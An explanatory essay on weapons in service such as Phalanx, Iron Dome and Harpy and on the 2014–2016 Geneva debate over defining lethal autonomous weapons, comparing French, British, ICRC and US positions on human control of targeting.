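# Weapons already in service and the Geneva meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

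## The weapons and how each one finds and strikes a target

Governments use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that could find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons and whose parties decide by consensus. They left the term undefined and treated the subject as a matter for the future, referring to "emerging technologies" in their mandate.

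Some weapons in service at the time could already find and attack targets largely on their own. Once a crew has switched a ship's Phalanx gun to automatic, the gun can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it with no further order. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a meeting it held that March, stated that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were in use.

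Most delegations, however, understood LAWS as weapons nobody had developed yet, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), a record by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban. The 2016 *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) named sixteen states that affirmed at the third meeting that LAWS did not exist, among them the United States, which makes Phalanx, and Israel, which makes Harpy. That claim can be true only if the weapons in service fall outside the term. Whether they do depends on what a person decides, and when, in using each one.

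The three meetings were informal meetings of experts. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first, on 13–16 May 2014. Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second, on 13–17 April 2015, and the third, on 11–15 April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 countries to 90 and then 94. The meetings could discuss the subject but not make law, and the chair then reported to the treaty's parties. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the third meeting could also agree by consensus on recommendations for further work.

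Much of the argument uses terms supplied by the ICRC, which calls selecting and attacking targets the *critical functions* of a weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of its second meeting, defines selecting as searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target. It defines attacking as using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying the target. The first definition is circular because it includes the word "selecting", and this matters because a machine may do all the searching and tracking after a person has decided what counts as a target.

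*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two modes of firing for air defences. With a *human in the loop*, the operator has to approve every launch. With a *human on the loop*, the system fires by itself within set limits while an operator watches and can abort.

### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a short-range gun used as a ship's last defence against missiles. Each mount carries a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon, a search radar, a tracking radar and the computer that connects them. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact file, gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. At that rate, a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds.

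People do their deciding beforehand. A commander orders the system on, and the crew can adjust the limits within which it will fire. The search radar then sweeps the surroundings of the ship, and the computer runs three checks on each object the radar picks up, which SIPRI lists as follows:

1. Is the object coming closer?
2. Would its predicted path take it into the ship?
3. Does its speed lie between a set minimum and a set maximum?

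The gun engages only objects that pass all three checks. An aircraft flying past at a distance fails the second. If several objects pass, the computer ranks them, generally putting the most imminent threat first. The mount then swings round and the gun fires. Before ceasing fire, the system uses its own sensors to assess whether it has destroyed the target.

None of these checks establishes what the object is. Many air defences have a device that queries approaching aircraft by radio, but it can identify only friendly ones, and SIPRI notes that such devices are uncommon on close-in weapons. Distinguishing threats from other objects therefore depends on geometry and speed, and on what the crew knows about the traffic around the ship. An operator can stop the gun at any moment. SIPRI assumes that these guns normally run with a human on the loop, but says public information on their rules of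 engagement is too scarce for detailed comparison.

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, is a land-based version of Phalanx. The US Army asked for it in 2004 to protect troops in Iraq, and the first two systems arrived there in May 2005. Extra radars detect an incoming round and work out where it came from, strobe lights warn people on the base to take cover, and the gun opens fire. A ship's Phalanx fires solid tungsten rounds that fall into the sea if they miss, whereas C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air.

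The other risk on land is hitting civilian aircraft. A speaker at the ICRC meeting of 2016 explained that the C-RAM computer constantly receives the flight paths of commercial and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it will fire. The commander decides when to activate the system and can shut it off. The land version engages only projectiles in the air, while the ship's gun can also fire on fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

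### The seconds an operator has

The power to stop the gun is more useful the longer a person has to use it, and the distances at which the system acts help give a rough estimate of that time. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a page on an enthusiasts' reference site, gives the distances for the version that entered service in 1988. In automatic control, the system ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres. The page gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 metres.

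The speed of the missile has to be an assumption. Take 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, for a subsonic missile skimming the sea, and 700 for a supersonic one. Dividing distance by speed gives the time to impact:

| Point on the missile's path | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| System ranks the threat (9,100 m) | 30 s | 13 s |
| Gun engages (3,600 m) | 12 s | 5 s |
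| Maximum effective range (1,490 m) | 5 s | 2 s |

Against the slower missile, an operator has about 18 seconds between the ranking and the first shot, and another 12 before the missile hits. Against the faster one, the first interval is about 8 seconds. The two lower ranges are hard to reconcile. If 1,490 metres better indicates where the rounds do damage, the gun fires effectively only in the last few seconds, whatever the operator does.

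Eighteen seconds is enough time to press a button, but very little time to confirm that a radar track is a missile unless the crew already has a good picture of what is flying nearby. If the crew had to approve each shot, approval would take up the same seconds, and several missiles arriving together would leave no time to spare. This is the practical argument for letting the gun fire by itself, and it is much stronger for supersonic missiles and mass attacks than for a single slow missile.

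Participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether such speeds realistically leave time for a person to intervene. The answer was that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. This reduces the time in which a mistake could happen, but it does not give a person more time to intervene in any one engagement.

Active protection systems shoot down anti-tank rockets just before they reach an armoured vehicle. This leaves no time for a person to authorise or even supervise the shot, so all 17 models that SIPRI examined go from detection to firing on their own. One German system reacts in under a thousandth of a second.

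### Aegis and Iron Dome

Aegis, the combat system of many US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Navy engineers have worked on integrating Phalanx with it, according to NAVSEA, the command responsible for the navy's ships. Unlike Phalanx, which is only defensive, Aegis can also conduct offensive missions.

Its radar and computers detect, track and rank objects much as other air defences do, but it differs in when the crew lets it fire unaided. SIPRI reports that the full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Officers authorise firing when they select that mode, instead of before each launch, though they can still halt an engagement. Because the crew can change the mode, the same ship may need human approval for every missile it fires at one moment and for none ten minutes later. This makes it hard to sort weapons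 into autonomous and non-autonomous by model name.

Iron Dome, an Israeli land-based system, protects an area as large as a city by firing interceptor missiles at rockets, shells and mortar rounds. Its radar tracks an incoming rocket, and its control unit then calculates where the rocket will land, which Phalanx does not do. Because a city-sized area contains a lot of ground where a rocket would do no harm, the system launches an interceptor only if the predicted landing spot makes that worthwhile, and it lets a rocket headed for an empty field fall.

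The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket, once its motor has burnt out, moves like any thrown object. Suppose that the radar measures its height *h*, its horizontal speed *u* and its upward speed *w*. Leaving air resistance aside, the rocket reaches level ground after

*t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. It lands at a distance of *u* × *t* from the point below it. A rocket at the top of its arc, 3,000 metres up and moving at 300 metres a second, would come down about 25 seconds later and 7.4 kilometres further on. An error of one per cent in the measured speed would shift that point by some 74 metres. A working system also has to allow for drag, but the principle is the same, and it explains how a computer can rule out a harmless rocket early in its flight.

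People have to judge which ground deserves protection and build that judgement into the configuration before the attack. It is less clear who then approves the launch. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer who spoke at the ICRC meeting, classed Iron Dome among the systems that are fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, and said it succeeded against 90 per cent of incoming threats. SIPRI describes crews either approving or supervising the launch, depending on how imminent the threat is. SIPRI's account seems safer, because a system's ability to act unaided doesn't show that its crews ordinarily let it do so.

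### Harpy

Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and searches an area for some time before it strikes. Unlike the defences described so far, which respond to incoming threats, it looks for targets far from the people who launched it. After its success against anti-aircraft missile defences in Lebanon in 1982, Israel built Harpy to destroy the radars that direct such missiles.

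Before launching Harpy, people choose the area where it may strike and load the "signatures" of the radars it is to attack. It then flies there by satellite navigation or along a stored route and turns on its seeker, which detects radar emissions. Stored rules may rank the possible targets, and if the preferred kind is absent, the weapon is supposed to go on to a secondary one. When it detects emissions that match a stored signature, it dives into the transmitter. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

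So a person chooses the type of target and the area, but not the particular radar. According to SIPRI, the newer Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours, during which a mobile radar can move and the people around it can change. The seeker measures only the radar's signal, so it gives no information about who is beside the antenna.

Two later models, the Harpy NG and the Harop, can also fly with a human in the loop, who follows the attack through the weapon's camera and can abort it until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, the month of the third Geneva meeting, and hit six Armenian targets, including a bus carrying volunteers. Its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop. The fully autonomous mode seems to be only for hunting radars.

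SIPRI found only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli, though its survey left out small models that stay in the air for less than half an hour. The United States, Britain and Germany each began developing similar weapons but gave up, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

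### Sensor-fuzed shells

The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells for use against vehicles. A gun crew fires a shell at an area where it believes there are enemy vehicles. Above that area, the shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground. If a submunition detects an object that matches the stored characteristics of a vehicle, it fires a metal slug into the object from above. Otherwise, it destroys itself.

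The crew chooses where to fire, and the sensors determine which vehicle there is hit. As with Harpy, no one can call the weapon back. But each submunition scans a much smaller patch of ground than Harpy does, and it strikes within one shell's flight time of the crew's decision, so the scene has little time to change. The ICRC considers loitering munitions more autonomous than these shells because they search a wider area for longer.

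Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that aircraft launch at armoured vehicles, falls somewhere between the two. Its operator judges the risk to civilians and friendly troops in an area before assigning it to the missile, which then searches there for targets of the right type. It can reportedly use radar images to rule out buses, cars and buildings.

### Sentry guns

Sentry guns are turrets that watch a border or a perimeter, and they are the only weapons in this group whose usual targets are people. SIPRI found just three models: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. The Super aEgis II, which is unrelated to the naval Aegis system, has cameras and heat sensors that can detect a person at three kilometres by day and 2.2 by night. Such sensors work mainly from heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

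As armies have used these guns, they sound an alarm when they detect a target, and an operator decides whether to shoot. Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 could also fire by itself. The maker of the Super aEgis II designed it to detect a target, give a spoken warning and fire without an operator. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the firm added a mode that keeps the gun locked until an operator enters a password. The firm says all its customers use that mode.

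### How common these weapons are

Automatic defences are common. In 2016 the ICRC reported that at least 30 states had weapons like Phalanx and Iron Dome, and the maker of Phalanx claimed 25 user countries for that system alone. A year later SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI's figure is higher mostly because it included long-range missile systems, among them a Soviet model from 1957, and systems that may need an operator's approval to fire. It is the better guide to how far the technology has spread, while the ICRC's figure is the better guide to how many states own short-range defences that can fire on their own.

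A defensive weapon can operate for longer after the last human decision than an offensive one. Some missile defences may stay switched on for as long as a threat lasts, which can be longer than a Harpy flies. However, their crews monitor them and can shut them down.

| Weapon | Area searched | Last human decision, and time from it to the strike | Type of target | Chance to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
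| Phalanx | Surroundings of one ship, to about 9 km | Switching on; open-ended | Missiles, aircraft, small boats | Yes, within seconds |
| C-RAM | Set zones above a base | Switching on; limited periods | Rockets, shells, mortar rounds | Yes, within seconds |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Radar coverage of the ship | Choosing the mode; open-ended | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Yes |
| Iron Dome | Approaches to a city or region | Approving the launch, seconds; or switching on, open-ended | Rockets and shells due to land on defended ground | Yes |
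| Harpy | Area set before launch | Launch; up to hours | Radar transmitters | None after launch |
| BONUS, SMArt 155 | Small patch under each submunition | Firing; flight of one shell | Vehicles | None after firing |
| Sentry guns, as used | A perimeter, to about 3 km | Operator's order to fire; moments | People | Yes, by withholding fire |

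## The case that weapons in service are automated and fall outside the subject

For nearly every weapon described so far, people decide in advance what it may fire at, and the weapon applies their rule. France, the United Kingdom and several other governments consider such weapons automated. They hold that autonomy begins well beyond this point and that the Geneva talks should not have covered weapons already in service.

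### The French and British definitions

France took this position at the first meeting. Wareham records that its delegation thought it premature to write a definition, but said that the technologies of concern exclude existing automated or remotely controlled systems. France associated autonomy with a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and the ability to adapt to a changing environment. It expected such weapons to need artificial intelligence that could learn by itself.

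A year later France put predictability first. According to Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, France reasoned that automated systems work in structured, predictable surroundings, whereas autonomous systems can work in open, changing ones, so their operators cannot always foresee what they will do. France linked this to a difference in software. A deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, and a non-deterministic one may not. A French delegate told Boulanin that none of this implied free will or moral judgement. An autonomous weapon would still carry out a task that people had set, but it could adapt how it did so.

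*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the third meeting, sets out the full definition France had by April 2016. Under this definition, a LAWS can move, adapts to its environment on land, at sea or in the air, and selects a target and fires lethal munitions without any human intervention or validation. It has no communication or control link with the chain of command. It also learns as its surroundings change, which makes its behaviour somewhat unpredictable. A French paper quoted in *Keeping Control* (2021) explicitly excluded supervised and remotely operated weapons.

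A British doctrine note of 2011, quoted by Boulanin, says that an autonomous system must understand a situation as well as a human would, and classes a system that merely follows rules as automated. In Geneva in 2016, British delegates described such a weapon as "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent and direction". It would grasp what a commander wanted and why, have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings and their context, and decide for itself whether to act or abort. It would not depend on human oversight, though a person might still be present. The delegates added that existing highly automated weapons "are not and should not be part of this ...".

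### Phalanx and Harpy under each definition

| Condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy, original model |
|---|---|---|
| France: moves by itself | No, the mount only turns | Yes |
| France: selects and fires without human validation | Yes | Yes |
| France: no link to the chain of command | No, the crew can stop it | Yes, once launched |
| France: learns and adapts, so is partly unpredictable | No, it applies fixed checks | No, it applies stored signatures and rules |
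| UK: understands a commander's intent | No | No |
| UK: has a sophisticated perception of context | No, it measures paths and speeds | No, it detects radar signals |

Both weapons fall outside both definitions, but Phalanx fails three of the four French conditions and Harpy fails only one. The French case for excluding Harpy therefore depends entirely on learning and predictability. That case is weaker than it looks, because nobody at the launch site knows which transmitter Harpy will hit, or when, and the territory it searches is hardly the structured environment that France associated with automated systems. France could reply that Harpy follows a fixed rule and that the uncertainty comes from its surroundings. That is fair, but "predictable" then describes the weapon's program and not what happens when someone uses it.

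The British definition excludes Harpy much more clearly, because the weapon stores the pattern of a radar's signal but no information about why a commander wants the radar destroyed. It will dive on the radar even if that reason disappears while it is in the air.

The British definition excludes too many other weapons. A weapon that patrolled a city for a week and shot anyone its cameras classified as carrying a rifle would count as automated, like Phalanx, because it would not understand a commander's intent.

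### Whether the line is a technical one

Engineers at the ICRC's 2016 meeting doubted that there was a line between automated and autonomous systems. According to the ICRC, all three speakers in one session agreed that no clear line exists. One of them saw no technical difference, since both kinds of system can run without human intervention once activated. At the first Geneva meeting, Sweden had called automation and autonomy a continuum, and the United States had warned that there were "no clean dividing lines".

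Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, who spoke at the ICRC meeting, argued that people call familiar technology "automatic" and new technology "autonomous". If he is right, the label depends on how familiar a machine is, and in twenty years people will call today's autonomous weapons automatic. He pointed out that the aerial torpedoes of the First World War were completely autonomous once launched.

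Hagström also explained that when engineers say a system handles unexpected events, they mean events that nobody foresaw in detail but that the designers' model of the environment covers. An aircraft's autopilot copes with gusts that no one predicted because its designers knew that wind speeds vary. Phalanx handles the unexpected in the same sense, since no one tells it beforehand where a missile will come from. Adaptation, which France treated as a mark of autonomy, therefore comes in degrees.

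The French distinction between kinds of algorithm is the best reply to Hagström, because it does not depend on familiarity. But it divides weapons oddly, since a determinist program can surprise users who do not know what its sensors will pick up, while a program with some randomness can behave very reliably within narrow limits. The British test has a different weakness. It treats a system as "automated" if it follows rules, but all software follows instructions of some kind, so every system qualifies until someone judges that a machine understands situations as a human does.

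### The reasons for leaving existing weapons out

One reason to exclude weapons already in service is that the mandate covers "emerging technologies", a phrase that hardly fits Phalanx, a gun in service since 1980. Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control* that France and the United States both argued that LAWS were a technology not yet in use. On a plain reading of the mandate, this is a good argument for leaving Phalanx off the agenda, but it does not settle whether Phalanx is autonomous.

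Even as an argument about the agenda, the case is incomplete, because new technology often arrives as an upgrade to an old weapon. In 2015 India spoke of "the creeping nature of technology with existing weapons systems" and asked at what point a changed weapon becomes a new one that needs a legal review. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* notes, for example, that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ in their software but could look the same from outside.

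A stronger reason is that people can predict what these weapons do and have judged them lawful. Speakers at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that existing systems stay predictable because users limit their tasks and where they operate. They said missile defences perform a single task in "uncluttered" surroundings, with little risk of hitting anything the law protects. Military lawyers periodically review C-RAM, and one speaker knew of no reported incident of civilian harm from it in 11 years.

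British delegates said in 2015 that a limited number of their defensive systems could operate in an automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters of that mode. They listed ten questions that targeting staff work through before a strike, and judged that no machine then available or envisaged could answer them. On this view, people make the judgement before the crew switches the system on, and the machine only carries it out.

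People can know a weapon's rules and still not know what it will shoot at. Another speaker at the ICRC meeting cited the American Patriot missile defence system, which in one period of operations apparently hit friendly forces in two of 13 engagements. Iron Dome has misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats. Setting parameters also does not distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones, since people would set them for both. Israel told the 2015 meeting that LAWS "will operate as designed and programmed by humans". A weapon can also be both autonomous and lawful. The ICRC counted existing weapons as autonomous but did not suggest that this made them illegal.

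Some governments might also reject a ban that covered defences they already use. The Czech Republic said in 2014 that it could agree to ban search-and-destroy operations with no human in the loop, but not to prohibit defence against aircraft. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, warned the same meeting that requiring "meaningful human control", the standard many delegations favoured, could call many existing systems into doubt. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single state that relies on automatic defences could block any text that might restrict them. Governments are also unlikely to explain in detail how their missile defences work, which would make negotiating over them difficult.

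This is probably the most powerful consideration in practice, but it doesn't bear on whether the weapons are autonomous. A treaty could define autonomy broadly and then exempt ship and base defences. The Czech position was close to that because it distinguished weapons by what they do, which would have protected Phalanx but not Harpy.

In 2016 India's delegation called the proposed definitions "self-serving" because they sought to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. The charge has some merit. Boulanin lists Phalanx, C-RAM, the BONUS shell and the Brimstone missile as systems that a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons would exclude from the discussion. Brimstone is British and BONUS partly French. But the charge also applies to governments that wanted a ban, and a self-serving definition may still be correct. India declined to offer a definition and proposed that the meeting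 settle the scope of the discussion instead.

### The claim that such weapons do not exist

Wareham lists sixteen states as saying in 2016 that LAWS did not exist. Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico were on the list and wanted a ban, so not all sixteen were defending their arsenals. Campaigners for a *pre-emptive* ban rely on LAWS being future weapons just as much as defenders of missile-defence programmes do. The Netherlands, which is not on the list, also said in the session on definitions that LAWS did not exist.

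These governments agreed less than it might seem, because they were denying the existence of different things. The Dutch meant a weapon that selects and engages targets without any human involvement or control, while the British meant one that understands its commander's intent. When the German chair's draft recommendations called it a "common understanding" that LAWS did not exist, Pakistan objected, and so did the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scientists and other academics. The group argued that several states were developing such weapons, which could be true even if none yet existed.

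Egypt accepted the claim that LAWS did not exist but used it to argue for a ban. Its delegate asked what the difficulty was in banning them beforehand if everyone agreed that they did not exist. Egypt also saw a contradiction in states having policies to regulate weapons they said they did not have. This second objection is weak, since a government can sensibly make rules before it needs them, but the question about a ban is harder to answer.

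British delegates said that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", although they had just given the meeting a detailed working definition. Brazil made the point better: states could ban earlier weapons without exact definitions because they had long experience of them, but nobody has seen a LAWS. Supporters of a ban could reply that the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995. France argued that autonomous systems might in some circumstances respect the laws of war better than people do. In 2014 it had also opposed a moratorium on testing and development, saying that this would hamper civilian research.

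Egypt's question is most awkward for states that set the threshold highest. France maintained that a weapon with no link to its commanders would be "militarily useless", because commanders need to know what is happening and to keep control. Both France and Britain thought LAWS might never exist. States could support a ban on a useless weapon without giving up much, but the ban would protect nobody. *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes a letter the British government sent the week after the 2016 meeting. In it, the government repeated that it would never seek to develop fully autonomous weapons, but opposed a treaty against them, partly because it considered existing law sufficient. Concern that the wording of a treaty might come to cover weapons in service would explain this reluctance better than any wish to keep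 the option of building LAWS.

### How the two positions have changed

Britain defended its definition for some years. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's letter *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (December 2017), officials denied that the definition left room for weapons with unacceptable autonomy. They wrote that any LAWS would be unable to meet the legal requirements of proportionality and discrimination and so would very probably be illegal already. That does not answer critics concerned about weapons below the threshold. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, called the threshold "concerningly high" and noted that British doctrine acknowledged that its definition differed from those of other countries and of industry. In June 2018 the Ministry of Defence still had "no plans to change" the definition.

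The British position had changed by 2023. Article 36 (2023) reported that the United Kingdom had endorsed a definition, citing a working paper submitted that year to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the formal body that has held the talks since 2017. The campaigners found that the definition broadly matched what they wanted states to regulate. In *Characterization of LAWS*, a 2023 statement to the GGE, the United Kingdom preferred characterising the weapons to defining them, because definitions risked "drawing arbitrary lines". It added that artificial intelligence could give degrees of autonomous functioning to weapons "both existing and emerging", which is hard to reconcile with its insistence in 2016 that existing weapons stay out of the discussion. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United Kingdom held that human judgement will always be necessary in the "development and use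 of autonomous weapons systems", wording that treats autonomous weapons as something armed forces may use.

France's position has changed less. Its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) still excludes automated and remotely piloted systems from any future framework, along with weapons whose autonomy is limited to minor functions such as holding altitude. But the paper also calls for distinguishing among lethal autonomous weapons themselves, on the grounds that autonomy will enter weapons gradually.

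The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces ministry, had drawn such a distinction that April. Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* separates LAWS from "partially autonomous" lethal weapons that remain under human control. It reserves "automated" for weapons in which automation performs only non-critical, low-level functions. Read literally, that category would no longer cover Phalanx, which determines by itself when to fire. A supervised gun of this kind would fit better among the partially autonomous weapons. The government has stayed closer to its 2016 language, and its 2024 submission to the UN still referred to the "potential emergence" of LAWS.

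## The case that some weapons in service are already autonomous

The French and British definitions both depend on a line between automated and autonomous weapons. At the first Geneva meeting, the ICRC proposed giving up the search for that line and having governments examine whether a person or the machine performs each weapon's critical functions. Wareham records that the ICRC's delegates asked whether the talks risked missing the point by dwelling on science fiction, and suggested a focus on "science fact".

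### The ICRC's definition and its reasons

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to that meeting, defined autonomous weapons as those that can "independently select and attack targets". By 2016 the ICRC had replaced "independently" with the plainer "without human intervention", and its definition covered "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Phalanx meets this definition once its crew has switched it to automatic, and Harpy meets it after launch. The definition does not require a weapon to be able to learn or to understand its commander's intent.

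In a paper for the third meeting, the ICRC (2016) argued that the core legal and ethical questions are the same whether a weapon is called "autonomous" or "highly automated". If a weapon picks its own targets, a government has to ask whether the weapon can do this within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, who would answer for an unlawful strike, and whether leaving the choice to a machine is ethically acceptable. The paper also argued that commanders who knowingly deploy a weapon whose effects they cannot predict may be criminally liable for serious violations if the decision was reckless.

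The ICRC also wanted to learn from armed forces' decades of experience with such weapons. It pointed to the limits on task and surroundings that keep missile defences predictable, as well as limits on the type of target and the duration of use, and the crew's ability to shut the weapon down. It expected weapons to become less predictable as they took on more tasks, moved more widely or adapted to their surroundings.

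People can exercise control when they develop a weapon, when they activate it and while it operates. The paper treats control at the first two stages as clear and considers whether it can make up for little or no control at the third. It suggests that a legal review might find that it can for a stationary defence with a single task and a short period of operation. It casts more doubt on this for weapons that "hunt" over wide areas, because nobody can say when or where they will strike. A torpedo that waits underwater in a capsule for long periods is another difficult case, because its owners may be unable to reach it with an order to stop.

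This approach counts both Phalanx and Harpy as autonomous, but distinguishes them because people keep Phalanx within much tighter limits. That seems more useful than the French and British definitions, which leave both weapons out of the discussion. Its weakness is that the limits are matters of degree, and in 2016 the ICRC did not say how large an area or how long a search would be too much.

### How the United States classes its own weapons

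The United States told the first meeting that there were "no clean dividing lines". It also said that current weapons had varying degrees of autonomy. Its delegates objected to talk of machines making decisions. They said that people set the criteria and the weapon compares what its sensors detect with those criteria. They preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control", which they thought did not capture everything people do in developing and using a weapon.

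The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The table applies the Directive's main categories to weapons in service.

| Category in the 2012 Directive | What people do | Special approval by senior officials | Weapons that seem to fit |
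|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Select a target or a specific group of targets | Not required | Most homing missiles |
| Human-supervised autonomous, for local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Activate the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary | Not required, unless it selects people as targets | Phalanx, C-RAM, Aegis in automatic mode |
| Other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | Activate or launch the weapon | Required before development and again before fielding | Harpy, if US forces owned it |

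The Directive exempts supervised defences against attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. The timings for Phalanx support the same practical argument. The Pentagon therefore calls these defences autonomous but permits them. When American delegates affirmed in 2016 that LAWS did not exist, they must have meant something narrower than the Directive's "autonomous weapon system".

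American delegates also cited existing weapons as evidence of the benefits of autonomy. In 2014 they said that autonomy could make weapons more accurate, and that defensive systems protected both soldiers and civilians against attacks with little warning. They suggested that a weapon able to deactivate itself at the last moment might prevent injuries when its operators had lost contact with it. The claim about accuracy is strongest for the systems they had in mind, since a good record against rockets over a base is little evidence of how a weapon would perform while looking for vehicles in a town.

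The Pentagon revised the Directive in January 2023. The new version kept the basic definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgment and the exemption for supervised local defence, although it now uses the term "operator-supervised" weapons. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets.

### Scharre and Arkin on weapons that already exist

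Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 Directive, and he spoke at the first two CCW meetings. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the text of his second talk, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the relationship between the person and the machine, the machine's intelligence, and the task it performs. Scharre considered the task the most important. He pointed out that a toaster and a mine are both simple automatic devices but do very different things.

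The task that mattered in Geneva was deciding to attack a particular target. A person who launches a homing missile at a chosen target has already made that decision, however sophisticated the missile's steering, whereas an autonomous weapon makes the decision itself, even if its program is simple. If Scharre is right, the British definition uses the wrong criterion, because it is based on how much a machine understands.

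Scharre told delegates that at least 30 nations already had autonomous weapons "of a limited type", namely defences with human-supervised modes. He thought their risks were contained because armed forces used them narrowly, an operator could intervene, and the crew was close enough to disable the machine by hand if it ignored a command to stop. That last safeguard is missing when a weapon defends an uncrewed vessel, as the 2023 revision allows.

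The next day, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015) told the same meeting that lethal, fully autonomous weapons did not exist, "with a few isolated exceptions". This fits Scharre's talk, because he used "fully autonomous" for systems in which nobody can intervene. In a later briefing, Scharre (2018) gave Harpy as an example of such a weapon and listed India, Turkey, South Korea and China as buyers. He also listed the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which was out of service by then. On this account, autonomous weapons are common, but few of them are unsupervised.

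Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the 2014 meeting that autonomous weapons, broadly defined, already existed. In his July 2013 article *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he had cited the Patriot missile system, Phalanx, anti-tank mines and loitering munitions as examples. Arkin's definition was close to the ICRC's, but he used the examples to argue against a ban. He compared a ban to Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow and thought it would be unenforceable. He preferred to control how armed forces used the weapons, and supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards.

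A ban is harder to agree when the weapon is already in service, but it isn't pointless. In 1997 governments agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which were already in wide use and, once laid, explode without any further human decision. Most states joined it, although several European ones have recently left.

Arkin's other argument was that people are unreliable under stress. He cited the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, apparently after fitting new information to what they already believed. The ship carried Aegis, but its captain made the decision to fire. The case shows that human approval does not always prevent mistakes, but it does not establish that an automatic mode would have identified the airliner correctly.

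### Which weapons speakers named in Geneva

Arkin's article named specific weapons, but speakers at the CCW meetings seem to have mostly discussed classes of weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* gives the title of Scharre's talk as "Existing systems and technologies: is there a trend towards increasing autonomy?" Wareham's summary of the talk mentions no particular weapon. Scharre's 2015 text refers to air and missile defences and to active protection systems for vehicles, but names no model. The ICRC's 2016 paper also discusses only classes.

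This may have contributed to "a strong sense of confusion" about what participants were discussing, which Scharre described in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* two months after the first meeting.

Delegates may have seen Arkin's list. CNAS's bibliography, *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, lists a UN Office at Geneva web address for his article, so the organisers probably circulated it for the first meeting. The article mentions Aegis only as the class of cruiser that carries Phalanx. No record has turned up of a speaker naming the Aegis combat system or the SGR-A1 sentry gun at any of the three CCW meetings, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, since Wareham's notes are summaries.

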